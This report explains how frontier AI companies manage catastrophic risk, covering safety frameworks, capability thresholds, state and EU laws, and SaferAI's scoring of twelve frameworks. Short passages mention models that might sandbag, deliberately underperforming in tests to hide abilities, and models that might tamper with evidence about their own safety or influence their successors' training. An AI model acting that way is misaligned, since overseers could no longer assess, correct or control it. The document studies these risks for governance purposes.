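# How good frontier AI companies' risk management is, and how reliably the risk of their most advanced models can be estimated

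## What does risk management mean at a frontier AI company?

A frontier AI company trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. Their models write software, answer scientific questions and work through long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The same capabilities that help a security engineer or a biologist can also help someone who means harm. Many of these companies therefore publish a safety framework, which is a policy for identifying, assessing and limiting severe risks from their frontier models. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the AI governance research centre GovAI. OpenAI's equivalent is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework.

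*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) defines risk management as the activities by which an organisation removes a risk, or reduces its likelihood and the severity of its consequences to an acceptable level. This requires deciding how much risk is acceptable and finding out whether the actual risk is below that level. Standards bodies have written rules for managing AI risk, but the paper notes that most of them are for narrow systems built for one kind of task.

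### The four parts

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), from the organisation SaferAI, is one detailed attempt to apply risk management methods from nuclear power, aviation and finance to frontier AI. It has four parts: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. It is a proposal for how companies ought to work, and no company's published framework contains all of it.

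Risk identification begins with the risks that researchers already know about. Campos and colleagues would let a company leave out a known risk only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model, and the company would have to record its reasons. The next step is to look for unknown risks. Open-ended red-teaming can help find them, because people attack or probe the system for problems without being restricted to a list of harms. These testers might notice, for example, that a model can take in very long documents. An assessor who considered only what the model had learned in training would miss that a user can supply dangerous material and get help with it.

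The remaining part of risk identification is risk modelling, which means writing out step by step how a model's ability could lead to harm. Nuclear engineers model risk with event trees, diagrams that run forward from a first failure to its possible consequences, and fault trees, which run backward from an accident to its possible causes. In an AI risk model, one step might be a criminal group using the AI to find weaknesses in other people's software.

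Analysis and evaluation start from a risk tolerance, which is the most risk a company will accept, stated either as a probability and severity of harm or as a described scenario. In aviation, the regulator sets it, and the US Federal Aviation Administration accepts less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. For AI, Campos and colleagues give a much rougher illustration of at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. They think regulators should set the real figure through a democratic process, and that each company should publish its own until then. A company that publishes none still has a tolerance in effect, because its choice of safeguards determines how much risk it takes, but outsiders can't see what it is.

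Nobody can measure the yearly chance of a catastrophe directly, so the company needs measurable stand-ins. A key risk indicator is a stand-in for the level of risk, such as a score on a test of dangerous ability. A key control indicator is a stand-in for how well a safeguard works, such as how often testers get past a model's refusals. The most important risk indicator is usually the model's own ability. Companies measure it with capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, here mostly abilities that could cause severe harm. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which stated safeguards become required.

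Each risk indicator is paired with a control indicator, so that if the risk indicator reaches a given value, the control indicator must reach a corresponding one. The risk tolerance links the two values, and setting any two of the three determines the third. A company that wants less risk at the same test score needs a stronger safeguard. If it can't strengthen the safeguard, it has to stop at a lower score. Campos and colleagues think this is often the case for the gravest risks, because few safeguards against them exist and the model's ability is the main thing a developer can vary.

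Risk treatment means putting safeguards in place and checking that they work. Some safeguards contain the model, mainly by protecting its weights (the numbers that training produces) from theft, since anyone who has the weights can run a copy. Others control how the model is used, by filtering questions and answers, training the model to refuse some requests, and checking who the customers are. The risk that remains is called residual risk, and Campos and colleagues want each company to record it in a register next to the risk before safeguards. For models capable of serious damage, they also want positive evidence that the model won't cause it. As of early 2025, they wrote, nobody had demonstrated a way to produce such evidence for language models that gave strong guarantees.

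Risk governance assigns responsibility for managing risks and for checking that work. Each risk has an owner among the senior managers. A chief risk officer advises and challenges those owners, and therefore doesn't make risk decisions. The board oversees senior management, and auditors with no stake in a launch test whether the process works. Listed companies and banks have used much of this structure for years. The reason for AI companies to adopt it is that people at every level of a company have an incentive to pass good news upward, so the leadership may hear only a small part of what it needs to know.

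### One invented model, from tolerance to release

The chain is easier to see in a case. Campos and colleagues offer a fictional rule. If a model scores 60% on Cybench, a public set of cybersecurity tasks, the company must protect it at security level 3, a grade on a published scale of protection against theft of model weights, in order to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1%. Suppose a company adopts this rule and trains a model called Heron. (Heron is invented, and so are its scores.)

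The company sets the tolerance before training begins. Its researchers know roughly how ability grew with computing power in earlier models and expect Heron to end near the 60% mark, so the security team starts work on level 3 early. Campos and colleagues want most risk management to happen before training, partly because strong security takes a long time to build and partly because a company close to release will feel pressure to compromise.

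Midway through training, Heron scores 35%, and work continues. At the end it scores 47%, which looks comfortably low. But Heron has learned to refuse requests that resemble hacking, and many of its failures are refusals. The testers retrain a copy to stop refusing, give it the tools an attacker would have, and rewrite the instructions they give it. The copy scores 64%, which reverses their conclusion. Using prompts, tools and further training to try to draw out a model's full ability in a test is called elicitation. Even 64% may be too low. OpenAI's framework treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a non-profit that tests AI models.

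Heron is now over the threshold, so an outside auditor inspects the company's security and finds it at level 2. Under the rule, the company must pause development. Some months later the security team reaches level 3, the auditor confirms it, and the company enters the residual risk in its register and resumes. Protection against theft doesn't stop a paying customer from coaxing attack code out of the model, so before release the company needs a second pair of thresholds, which combines the same test score with a limit on how often testers get past the filters. The company releases Heron only if the filters meet that limit, and it keeps testing after release because someone may later build better tools around the same model.

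The link between 60% and 1% is the doubtful part. It is unclear why the score should be 60% rather than 50% or 75%. Campos and colleagues propose that experts judge which tasks a model must master to raise a criminal group's odds of success by a given amount. They concede that such links are hard to establish with present methods, and AI risk is difficult to quantify in general.

Real frameworks follow the outline of this chain but are less precise about the numbers. In *Preparedness Framework v2*, OpenAI commits to setting measurable thresholds for each area of danger and not deploying a model past them until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The framework has two levels. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model at High could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one at Critical could open unprecedented ones. At Critical, OpenAI also requires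 safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had become the first to reach Critical, for cybersecurity, and so required stronger safeguards. The framework may soon change, since Constantin (2026) had reported two weeks earlier, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was revising it.

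Anthropic has moved further from the fixed rule. The July 2026 edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still matches thresholds to safeguards, but it separates what the company plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic declines to commit to the recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Anthropic also thinks it is too early to specify in detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold, so it asks for a strong argument at the time instead. This has some merit, because a number fixed in advance may be wrong. But it gives up much of the purpose of the if-then rule, which was to settle the question before anyone had a finished model and a reason to release it. Anthropic also acknowledges that companies may have very different ideas of a good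 assessment.

### The risks that companies track

METR found that the frameworks most often cover three dangers: help with biological weapons (which companies usually group with chemical ones), cyberattacks, and automated AI research. Some also cover loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

Automated AI research is a concern alongside weapons because, if models take over the work of improving models, all the other dangerous abilities may arrive before anyone has built safeguards for them. Anthropic will consider its threshold met if its models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at competitive cost, which it takes to mean within a factor of five. It will also consider the threshold met if AI progress is twice as fast as before, plausibly because of the automation, and looks set to accelerate further.

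On loss of control, Anthropic is concerned about AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage with irreversible effects. It expects the danger to arise first inside AI companies, where a model might influence how its successors are trained or tamper with evidence about its own safety.

For weapons and cyberattack, many thresholds depend on uplift, which is how much a model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with other available means. Companies use different baselines for this comparison. METR's extracts show that Amazon compares its models with public research and existing tools such as internet search, while OpenAI compares the help a novice gets in making a known biological or chemical threat with the help available from 2021 tools. For novel weapons, Anthropic gives the example of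 a baseline world with only the best AI models of 2023. The choice of baseline matters because a company that compared each model only with what was already on the market could find a small uplift every time while the total kept growing.

### Why accidents may teach too late

Older industries learned much of what they know from accidents. After an aircraft crashes, investigators find the cause and the regulator changes the rules for the rest of the fleet. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons why this may not be good enough for frontier AI. Some of the harms, such as an attack with an AI-designed biological weapon, could be global or irreversible, leaving no chance to do better next time. Abilities may grow quickly and unpredictably, ahead of any safeguard. Models might deliberately underperform in tests to hide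 what they can do, which researchers call sandbagging. And companies that expect enormous rewards from AI have a strong motive to hurry.

The argument concerns the worst cases, and companies can still learn from lesser ones. OpenAI reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it cut its research systems off from the live internet and extended its monitoring after a July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Lesser incidents can expose weak safeguards, but a company can't use them to estimate how likely an engineered pandemic is.

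For harms that have never happened, a company has to argue in advance that the risk is acceptable. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable in a stated setting. It may rest on the claim that the model lacks the dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if the model had it, or that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. In September 2026, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI called such cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because of the complexity that emerges at each new level of ability. By November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases. It also required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to public release, and it had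 held back one model, GPT‑6.1 Astra, to give itself more time to meet its safety standards.

### Written down, followed, correct

Three questions about a company's risk management are easily confused: whether the company has written down its process, whether it follows that process, and whether the process produces a correct assessment of the risk.

If Heron's auditor had found security at level 2 and the managers had continued development anyway, the rule would still be on the company's website, and someone grading the document would give it the same mark. If everyone had followed every rule but the testers had stopped at the first score of 47%, Heron would have complete records and a dangerous model with too little protection. Conversely, a company with no written process may release a harmless model by luck.

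Much of the public evidence covers only what companies have committed to in writing. Stelling and colleagues score companies' documents, and they acknowledge that documented commitments may not reflect actual practice and that they assess whether a commitment is present rather than how good it is. California's law SB 53 also addresses whether companies follow their commitments. It sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, although Stelling and colleagues think it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. A company can also narrow the gap between what it says and what it does by promising less. Discussing Anthropic's rewritten policy of 2026, GovAI judged it better on balance to be honest about constraints than to retain commitments that a company won't follow.

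Checking whether the answer is correct is harder. In an earlier version of its policy, which METR quotes, Anthropic promised an outside review roughly once a year, covering "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A company could pass such a review every year even if it underestimated the risk from its models tenfold.

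## How many companies have a published process?

At least twelve companies had published a safety framework by December 2025. The number may have risen since, because California began requiring some companies to publish one in January 2026. The total also depends on what is counted. Some tallies include frameworks that a company has only announced, a single company may have two documents, and regulators may hold others that the public can't read.

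### From one policy to twelve

METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and Anthropic published one that September. At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write their own under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The pledge was voluntary, and its terms, which the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reproduces, were loose. Each company was to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless the company adequately reduced them. It could define those thresholds by the model's abilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people would use the model, as long as someone could assess whether the model had crossed them.

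The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a review with advisers from 30 countries, found at least twelve companies with frameworks in November 2025, more than double the number at the start of the year. So at most five companies had one in January 2025, seven months after the Seoul summit.

METR listed the same twelve companies in December 2025. They include AI laboratories, cloud and chip companies, the South Korean internet company Naver, and G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi. METR checked each document for nine common elements: capability thresholds, security for model weights, safeguards on released models, conditions for halting a release, conditions for halting development, tests that elicit a model's full capabilities, a timetable for testing, accountability, and a plan for updates. The totals are in the right-hand column of the table.

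| Company | Framework in December 2025 | Elements present, out of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, v2.2 | 9 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, Version 2 | 9 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, Version 3.0 | 9 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | 9 |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | 9 |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | 9 |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | 8 |
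| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | 7 |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | 6 |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | 5 |
| NVIDIA | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | 5 |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | 4 |

Only half of the twelve have all nine elements. If a safety framework had to include capability thresholds, only nine would qualify, and those from Naver, NVIDIA and Cohere would not. Cohere's is the least typical, covering malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code. According to Stelling and colleagues, Cohere deliberately leaves out nuclear and radiological weapons and self-replicating AI because it considers research into their likelihood too immature. METR still counts Cohere's framework, which is reasonable for a survey of what companies have published, but it means that not all twelve frameworks are plans for preventing a catastrophe.

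### The companies without one

Stelling and colleagues also name six companies that signed at Seoul but published no process: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Twelve of the twenty signatories had published one, so two appear on neither list. Alibaba and DeepSeek, two of China's best-known AI developers, had neither signed nor published.

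The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, checked again in 2026. It graded nine companies, which it chose mainly for the capability of their models, while including at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. It found published frameworks at five of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) and none at Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek or Mistral. Mistral and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, had both promised a framework at Seoul.

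Z.ai had seemed the most likely of the four to publish a framework. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) reported in December 2025 that the company had indicated it was developing a plan for existential risk (risk to humanity's survival). Six months later it had no published framework, although it answered the institute's survey and the graders credited it with some useful arrangements for responding to incidents. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek have all joined a Chinese set of commitments from July 2025, under which companies are to define "realistic safety risk baselines". For Mistral, the institute found only the Seoul pledge.

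The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so its results would not include a framework that any of the four published later. They also would not include a document that a company had given to a regulator in confidence. Chinese rules from 2023 require providers to report unlawful AI-generated content and misuse to the authorities, but the institute notes that these reports are not directly connected to catastrophic risk.

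All this makes it hard to give a firm total for December 2026. The five frameworks the institute found belong to companies already among METR's twelve, and it didn't look at the other seven. At least twelve companies have therefore published a framework at some point, but that count is weaker evidence of how many keep one up to date.

### When publication became a legal duty

Until 2026, a company that broke its Seoul promise risked little more than embarrassment. That changed for some companies on 1 January, when California's SB 53 took effect. According to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), the law defines a "frontier developer" as one that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A "large frontier developer" also had gross revenue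 above $500 million in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* points out that the definition applies from the start of training, so a developer can come under the law before it has a finished model.

Only large developers have to publish a framework. The framework must describe how the company draws on national and international standards, how it assesses whether a model has reached a dangerous threshold, and what safeguards it applies. The company must review the framework at least once a year. Before releasing a new or substantially changed model, the company must also publish a report on the model's capabilities and limitations and the results of its safety assessments. A smaller company that trains an equally powerful model must publish a transparency report but not a framework.

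Developers also give the state some information that isn't made public. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days, and must disclose an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

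It is unclear how many companies this covers. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* roughly estimates five to eight, but it also claims that no existing model has reached the computing threshold, which seems inconsistent with any company being covered. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, a legal summary from July 2026, says a handful of models exceed the threshold and reports a projection of about 30 by 2027. In November 2026, *Trust but Verify*, a study from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, still listed which companies the policy should cover and how detailed their frameworks should be among the choices California faced in implementing the law.

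On Mondaq's reading, the law covers developers based outside California if their models are accessible to users in the state and they meet the other conditions. That could include some of the companies with no published framework. Alibaba's revenue, for example, is far above $500 million, so the main open question is how much computing power it has used to train a single model.

New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, uses the same computing threshold and also requires large frontier developers to write, follow and publish a framework. In the Future of Life Institute's comparison of the laws' duties, the clearest difference is the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident, which is 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026 that also requires yearly outside audits. A company that sells the same model across the United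 States will probably write one framework to satisfy all three states, so these laws may add fewer frameworks than their number suggests.

The European Union's threshold is 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, so its rules cover more models. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, governments agree on the broad outline of frontier AI rules but disagree on definitions and scope. The tenfold gap between the thresholds is a good example of that disagreement. The EU's AI Act imposes legal duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning risk of large-scale harm. Signing the accompanying Code of Practice is optional, but a provider can use it to show that it complies with the Act.

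The Code's safety and security chapter requires signatories to define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, based on model capabilities. The tiers must include at least one that the model hasn't yet reached. This is useful because it stops a company from writing a framework that covers only capabilities its models already have. Signatories must also leave a margin for error and explain why their approach keeps risk acceptable.

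Signatories supply their frameworks to the EU AI Office, which oversees these models, while California's SB 53 requires companies to publish theirs conspicuously on their own websites. This complicates the count, because a company with nothing on its website may still have a framework on file in Europe, and an outside researcher has no simple way to find out.

### What the different counts include

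The new laws have also led the same companies to publish more documents. ZwillGen, a law firm, warned clients that California's SB 53 might force them to rewrite existing safety protocols and combine their policies in a single framework. Anthropic instead published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy. The compliance framework starts from harms of about the size named in SB 53 (more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage), while the policy uses "catastrophic risk" to mean far worse outcomes, such as threats to human existence. The compliance framework also applies mainly to models that Anthropic has released to customers, so other procedures cover much of the company's internal use.

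OpenAI similarly released a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, on the day the Illinois House passed its bill. It is designed to match the three state laws and sits alongside the older Preparedness Framework. Meta also has two documents, although the newer one, its Advanced AI Scaling Framework of April 2026, is labelled "Version 2" and looks like a successor to the first. Google DeepMind updated its framework in the same month. All of these companies had already published a framework, so the half-year's many announcements added none of them to the list.

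Counting announcements can also overstate the number of published frameworks. Bengio and colleagues describe their twelve companies as having "published or announced" one. That wording doesn't affect this year's count, because METR found a published document for every company they name. It could in another year, since a company may announce a framework many months before publishing it, or never finish it. For example, every Seoul signatory had in a sense announced a framework in 2024.

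The largest totals come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), but they count reports to a voluntary scheme rather than companies with a published process. The OECD runs the scheme at the request of the G7 countries, and organisations use it to report how they apply a code of conduct for advanced AI, known as the Hiroshima Process code. *Inside AI risk management* (Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo, 2026) gives 25 published reports for 2025 and another 31 submitted between June and September 2026. The two figures can't be added to get a number of organisations, because the same organisation may have reported in both years. The 2025 figure also depends on the date of the count. In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues cited an OECD analysis of 20 participants.

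These organisations include far more than frontier AI companies. The scheme is open to any organisation that develops or deploys advanced AI, and the OECD simplified the form in 2026 partly to attract small and medium-sized businesses. The rise from 25 reports to 31 may therefore have nothing to do with the companies that build the most capable models. A report also has a different purpose from a framework. An organisation uses it to describe what it does, under seven headings that range from risk identification to research spending and the labelling of AI-generated content, but needn't state in advance what would make it delay a model.

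These totals do not measure how good a framework is or whether staff use it. For example, they record only that xAI went from a draft to a published framework. Stelling and colleagues report that the draft contained specific capability thresholds, which xAI removed from the final version in August 2025. A month earlier, the company had released its model Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of cyberattack ability. The final version does set numerical limits for biological and chemical risks and for loss of control, but the Future of Life Institute found no specific safeguards attached to them.

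## How do the published frameworks compare with practice in other high-risk industries?

The published frameworks do badly when measured against good practice in nuclear power, aviation and finance. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same twelve frameworks that METR had listed. The best, Anthropic's, got 34%, and the median was 18%. The study comes from SaferAI and uses criteria from the framework that Campos and colleagues drew up there.

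The comparison is indirect. Stelling and colleagues turned the principles of established risk management into a checklist and looked for each item in the AI companies' documents, but they didn't score an airline or a nuclear operator. Anthropic's score of 34% therefore means its framework goes about a third of the way to an ideal. Nobody knows how a well-run airline's public documents would score on the same checklist.

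### How a document becomes a percentage

The checklist has 65 criteria covering risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. Scorers gave each of the twelve companies 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. A score of 0% means the company doesn't mention the subject, 25% means there is some evidence of early thinking, 50% means a structured approach with important gaps, 75% means substantial detail with minor gaps, and 100% means exemplary treatment. Firm wording such as "we will" scores higher than loose wording such as "we may consider".

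One researcher gave the initial scores for identification, analysis and treatment, and a second gave those for governance. Two others then checked that the reasons for every score were sound and that the team had treated all the companies alike. They revised the scores until little disagreement remained. The team read more than 100 pages of frameworks and wrote more than 100,000 words explaining its scores, so companies and sceptics can look up the reasons for any score and dispute them.

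The overall percentage is a weighted average, with weights that reflect the team's own view of what matters most. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025), a score sheet from July, shows how the average is calculated. It numbers its criteria as SaferAI does and appears to reproduce SaferAI's ratings at the time. The "decision-making" category has four equally weighted criteria. OpenAI got 10% for giving each risk an owner, 0% for having a risk committee of managers, 50% for its rules on whether to go ahead with a model, and 50% for its procedures for escalating incidents. The average is 27.5%, which the sheet rounds to 28%. Decision-making makes up a quarter of the governance score, and governance makes up a quarter of the total, so a perfect score for the risk committee would have raised OpenAI's overall score by about 1.6 percentage points.

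An average of this kind lets strength in one area offset weakness in another. A company can make up for a lack of internal auditors with thorough public disclosure, though a bank supervisor would be unlikely to accept that trade. The total is a fair guide to how much of the checklist a company has covered, but a poor one to whether the missing items are those that would prevent an accident.

### The scores

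| Company | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment | Risk governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
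| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Peer ceiling | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

No company reaches 50% in any of the four parts. Anthropic scores higher than OpenAI overall only because of governance. OpenAI averages about 33% across the other three parts, and Anthropic about 29%. A ranking based mainly on how companies identify and analyse risk would put OpenAI first and Meta second.

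Google DeepMind's place below Meta is surprising, and other assessors put the two in the opposite order. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by Zach Stein-Perlman, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, and the Future of Life Institute also ranks Google DeepMind higher. Stelling and colleagues say the rankings differ because the other assessors give credit for safety research and system cards (the reports companies publish with their models), while SaferAI counts only what a company writes in its framework. Meta's framework describes concrete threat scenarios, such as a model breaking into a well-protected corporate network from start to finish. Google DeepMind's framework relies more on discretionary phrases, such as "may be updated if deemed necessary" for its safety cases.

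Some individual scores were very good despite the low totals. Amazon got 74% for its security measures, which it describes over nearly three pages, including the encryption standards. Anthropic got 100% for stating how often it would test its models, because it gave both a time interval and an increase in computing power that would trigger new tests. Naver, which ranked near the bottom overall, got 90% on the same criterion for promising tests every three months, or sooner if performance rises sixfold.

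### What companies could reach by copying each other

The last row of the table is the "peer ceiling", the score a hypothetical company would get if it copied the best existing provision on every criterion. In an example with two equally weighted criteria, Company A gets 75% for internal audit and 10% for its search for unknown risks, which averages 42.5%. Company B gets 25% and 50%, which averages 37.5%. A company that copied A on audit and B on unknown risks would average 62.5%.

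Across all 65 criteria the ceiling is 54%, three times the median. It is highest for governance, at 75%, because good provisions exist but are scattered across companies. G42 has a risk committee of managers, OpenAI has an internal group that advises its leadership on safety, Naver gives final decisions to its board or the board's risk committee, and Microsoft explains how its framework fits into the rest of its corporate governance. Each company scored 90% for that item. They had little to invent, because banks, airlines and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and auditors. Most of the shortfall in governance therefore comes from companies not adopting practices that are already available.

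A company that adopted the best practices from every framework would score only 39% on risk analysis, the lowest such score for any part of the checklist. This is because no company has written down how likely a catastrophe it would accept, or how often it would allow its filters to fail. Stelling and colleagues suggest that mature methods for this may not exist yet, in which case companies can't close the gap by reading each other's frameworks.

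The ceiling probably overstates how good the industry's frameworks are. It takes the highest of twelve scores for each criterion, and some of those will be highest partly because the scorers read one document generously. Adding more companies can only raise it. Sixteen of the 65 top scores come from companies other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. This may mean that the leaders could learn from smaller developers. It may also be that a promise is easy to make for a company that doesn't expect to build a model dangerous enough to test it, a possibility that Stelling and colleagues also raise.

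### What nearly all the frameworks lack

Most companies track between two and four kinds of danger, and hardly any commit to looking for others. Nine of the twelve scored 0% for having a process to find unknown risks, and the remaining three scored no more than 10%. In an early version of its framework, OpenAI did set up a workstream to add new categories of risk, and acknowledged that its list was almost certainly incomplete. Meta is a partial exception today. It plans workshops and threat modelling exercises that could identify new risks, and it commits to designing tests for any they find. But it would add a new risk only if a model could carry out a whole threat scenario, so an ability that helped with half of one might go unrecorded.

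AI companies' risk tolerances are vague even for the known dangers. Aviation regulators can state the rate of catastrophic failure they will accept, but no AI company has published an equivalent. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI's figures for misuse are more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Both definitions give the size of the harm but not its probability, so they don't distinguish a model with a one-in-ten chance of killing thousands of people next year from one with a one-in-a-million chance.

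The indicators that should follow from the risk tolerance are also mostly missing. Eight companies scored 10% or less for giving numerical thresholds for their key risk indicators. A typical threshold is "meaningful uplift", with no definition of how much uplift is meaningful. OpenAI is more specific about AI that improves itself. One of its thresholds is progress equal to the step from its model o1 to its model o3 in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. No company gives a number for safeguards on released models, such as the largest share of attacks that may get past a filter. Google DeepMind comes closest to justifying which safeguards it pairs with each threshold. It matches levels of ability with published grades of security and gives reasons for some of the pairings. It scored 50% for this, while half the companies scored 10% or less.

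The frameworks are even weaker on measures against loss of control. Campos and colleagues want companies to provide positive evidence that dangerous models are safe, and the median score on this criterion is 6%. OpenAI scores highest, at 30%, largely because it lists properties it would like to be able to demonstrate, such as that a model can't carry out tasks autonomously. Anthropic promises to develop "an affirmative case" for safety without describing how, and Google DeepMind reports that it is researching the problem. The scores may be low because researchers don't yet know which measures would work. Even so, an outsider who read all twelve frameworks would have little idea how ready any company is.

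When companies describe what they would do, they often word it so that they aren't bound to do it. xAI writes that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risk is material and unjustifiable. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI share the top score of 50% for promising to halt development when safeguards fall short, but all four commitments have gaps. OpenAI's, for example, doesn't cover withdrawing a model that is already in use. Executives usually make the final decision. OpenAI's leadership can decide without its own safety advisers, and at Anthropic the decision rests with the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Some companies have also weakened commitments from one version of their frameworks to the next.

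Another way to avoid a fixed limit is to measure risk relative to competitors. Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. In the version of its framework that SaferAI scored, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous model without equivalent safeguards. This is partly reasonable, because a careful company prevents little harm if the same help is available elsewhere. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has also argued that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage. But when several companies use each other as the baseline, one careless company can lower the standard for all of them.

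The documents mostly leave out the people who might object to such a decision. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, scored 0% for internal audit. Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, because its framework falls under the company's general internal audit. It is unclear, however, whether the auditors would examine the AI risks or only check whether staff had followed the procedure. Eight companies have no executive risk officer. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer comes closest to that role, but also approves decisions to train and release models, and so may be reviewing their own work. All twelve companies scored 0% for promising to let outside testers write up their findings without interference.

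### How much weight the scores can bear

The same document can get different marks from the same organisation. OpenAI's April 2025 framework got 50% in the July 2025 score sheet for its rules on whether to go ahead with a model, and 75% in the later study, though the framework hadn't changed. Stelling and colleagues also revised the study in 2026, replacing "Companies" with "Providers" in its title. The revision moved Anthropic from 35% to 34% and the peer ceiling from 52% to 54%. These shifts are small and don't change the broad picture, but they show that Anthropic's one-point lead over OpenAI is too small to matter and that the order of Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA means little.

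A more important problem is that the scores reward having a commitment, whatever its quality. A company could set a capability threshold so high that its models would become dangerous long before they reached it, and still score well for having one. It could promise an outside audit and hire an auditor who knows little about AI. These errors make a framework look better than it is. The scores can also miss precautions that a company takes but has never put in writing. Stelling and colleagues answer that companies ought to write these down, which is reasonable for a test of public accountability but doesn't help anyone who wants to know how safe a company is.

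SaferAI also discloses a conflict of interest: it helped write the framework of G42, which came third, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. Some of G42's success surely comes from having advisers who knew what a framework ought to contain. G42 got 90% for its committee of managers, when the next best company got 25%, and 90% for committing to yearly external audits. On the weights in the July 2025 score sheet, leaving out G42's committee score would lower the peer ceiling by about one point. The conflict doesn't explain why the other eleven scores are so low, and even with SaferAI's help, G42 scored only 24%.

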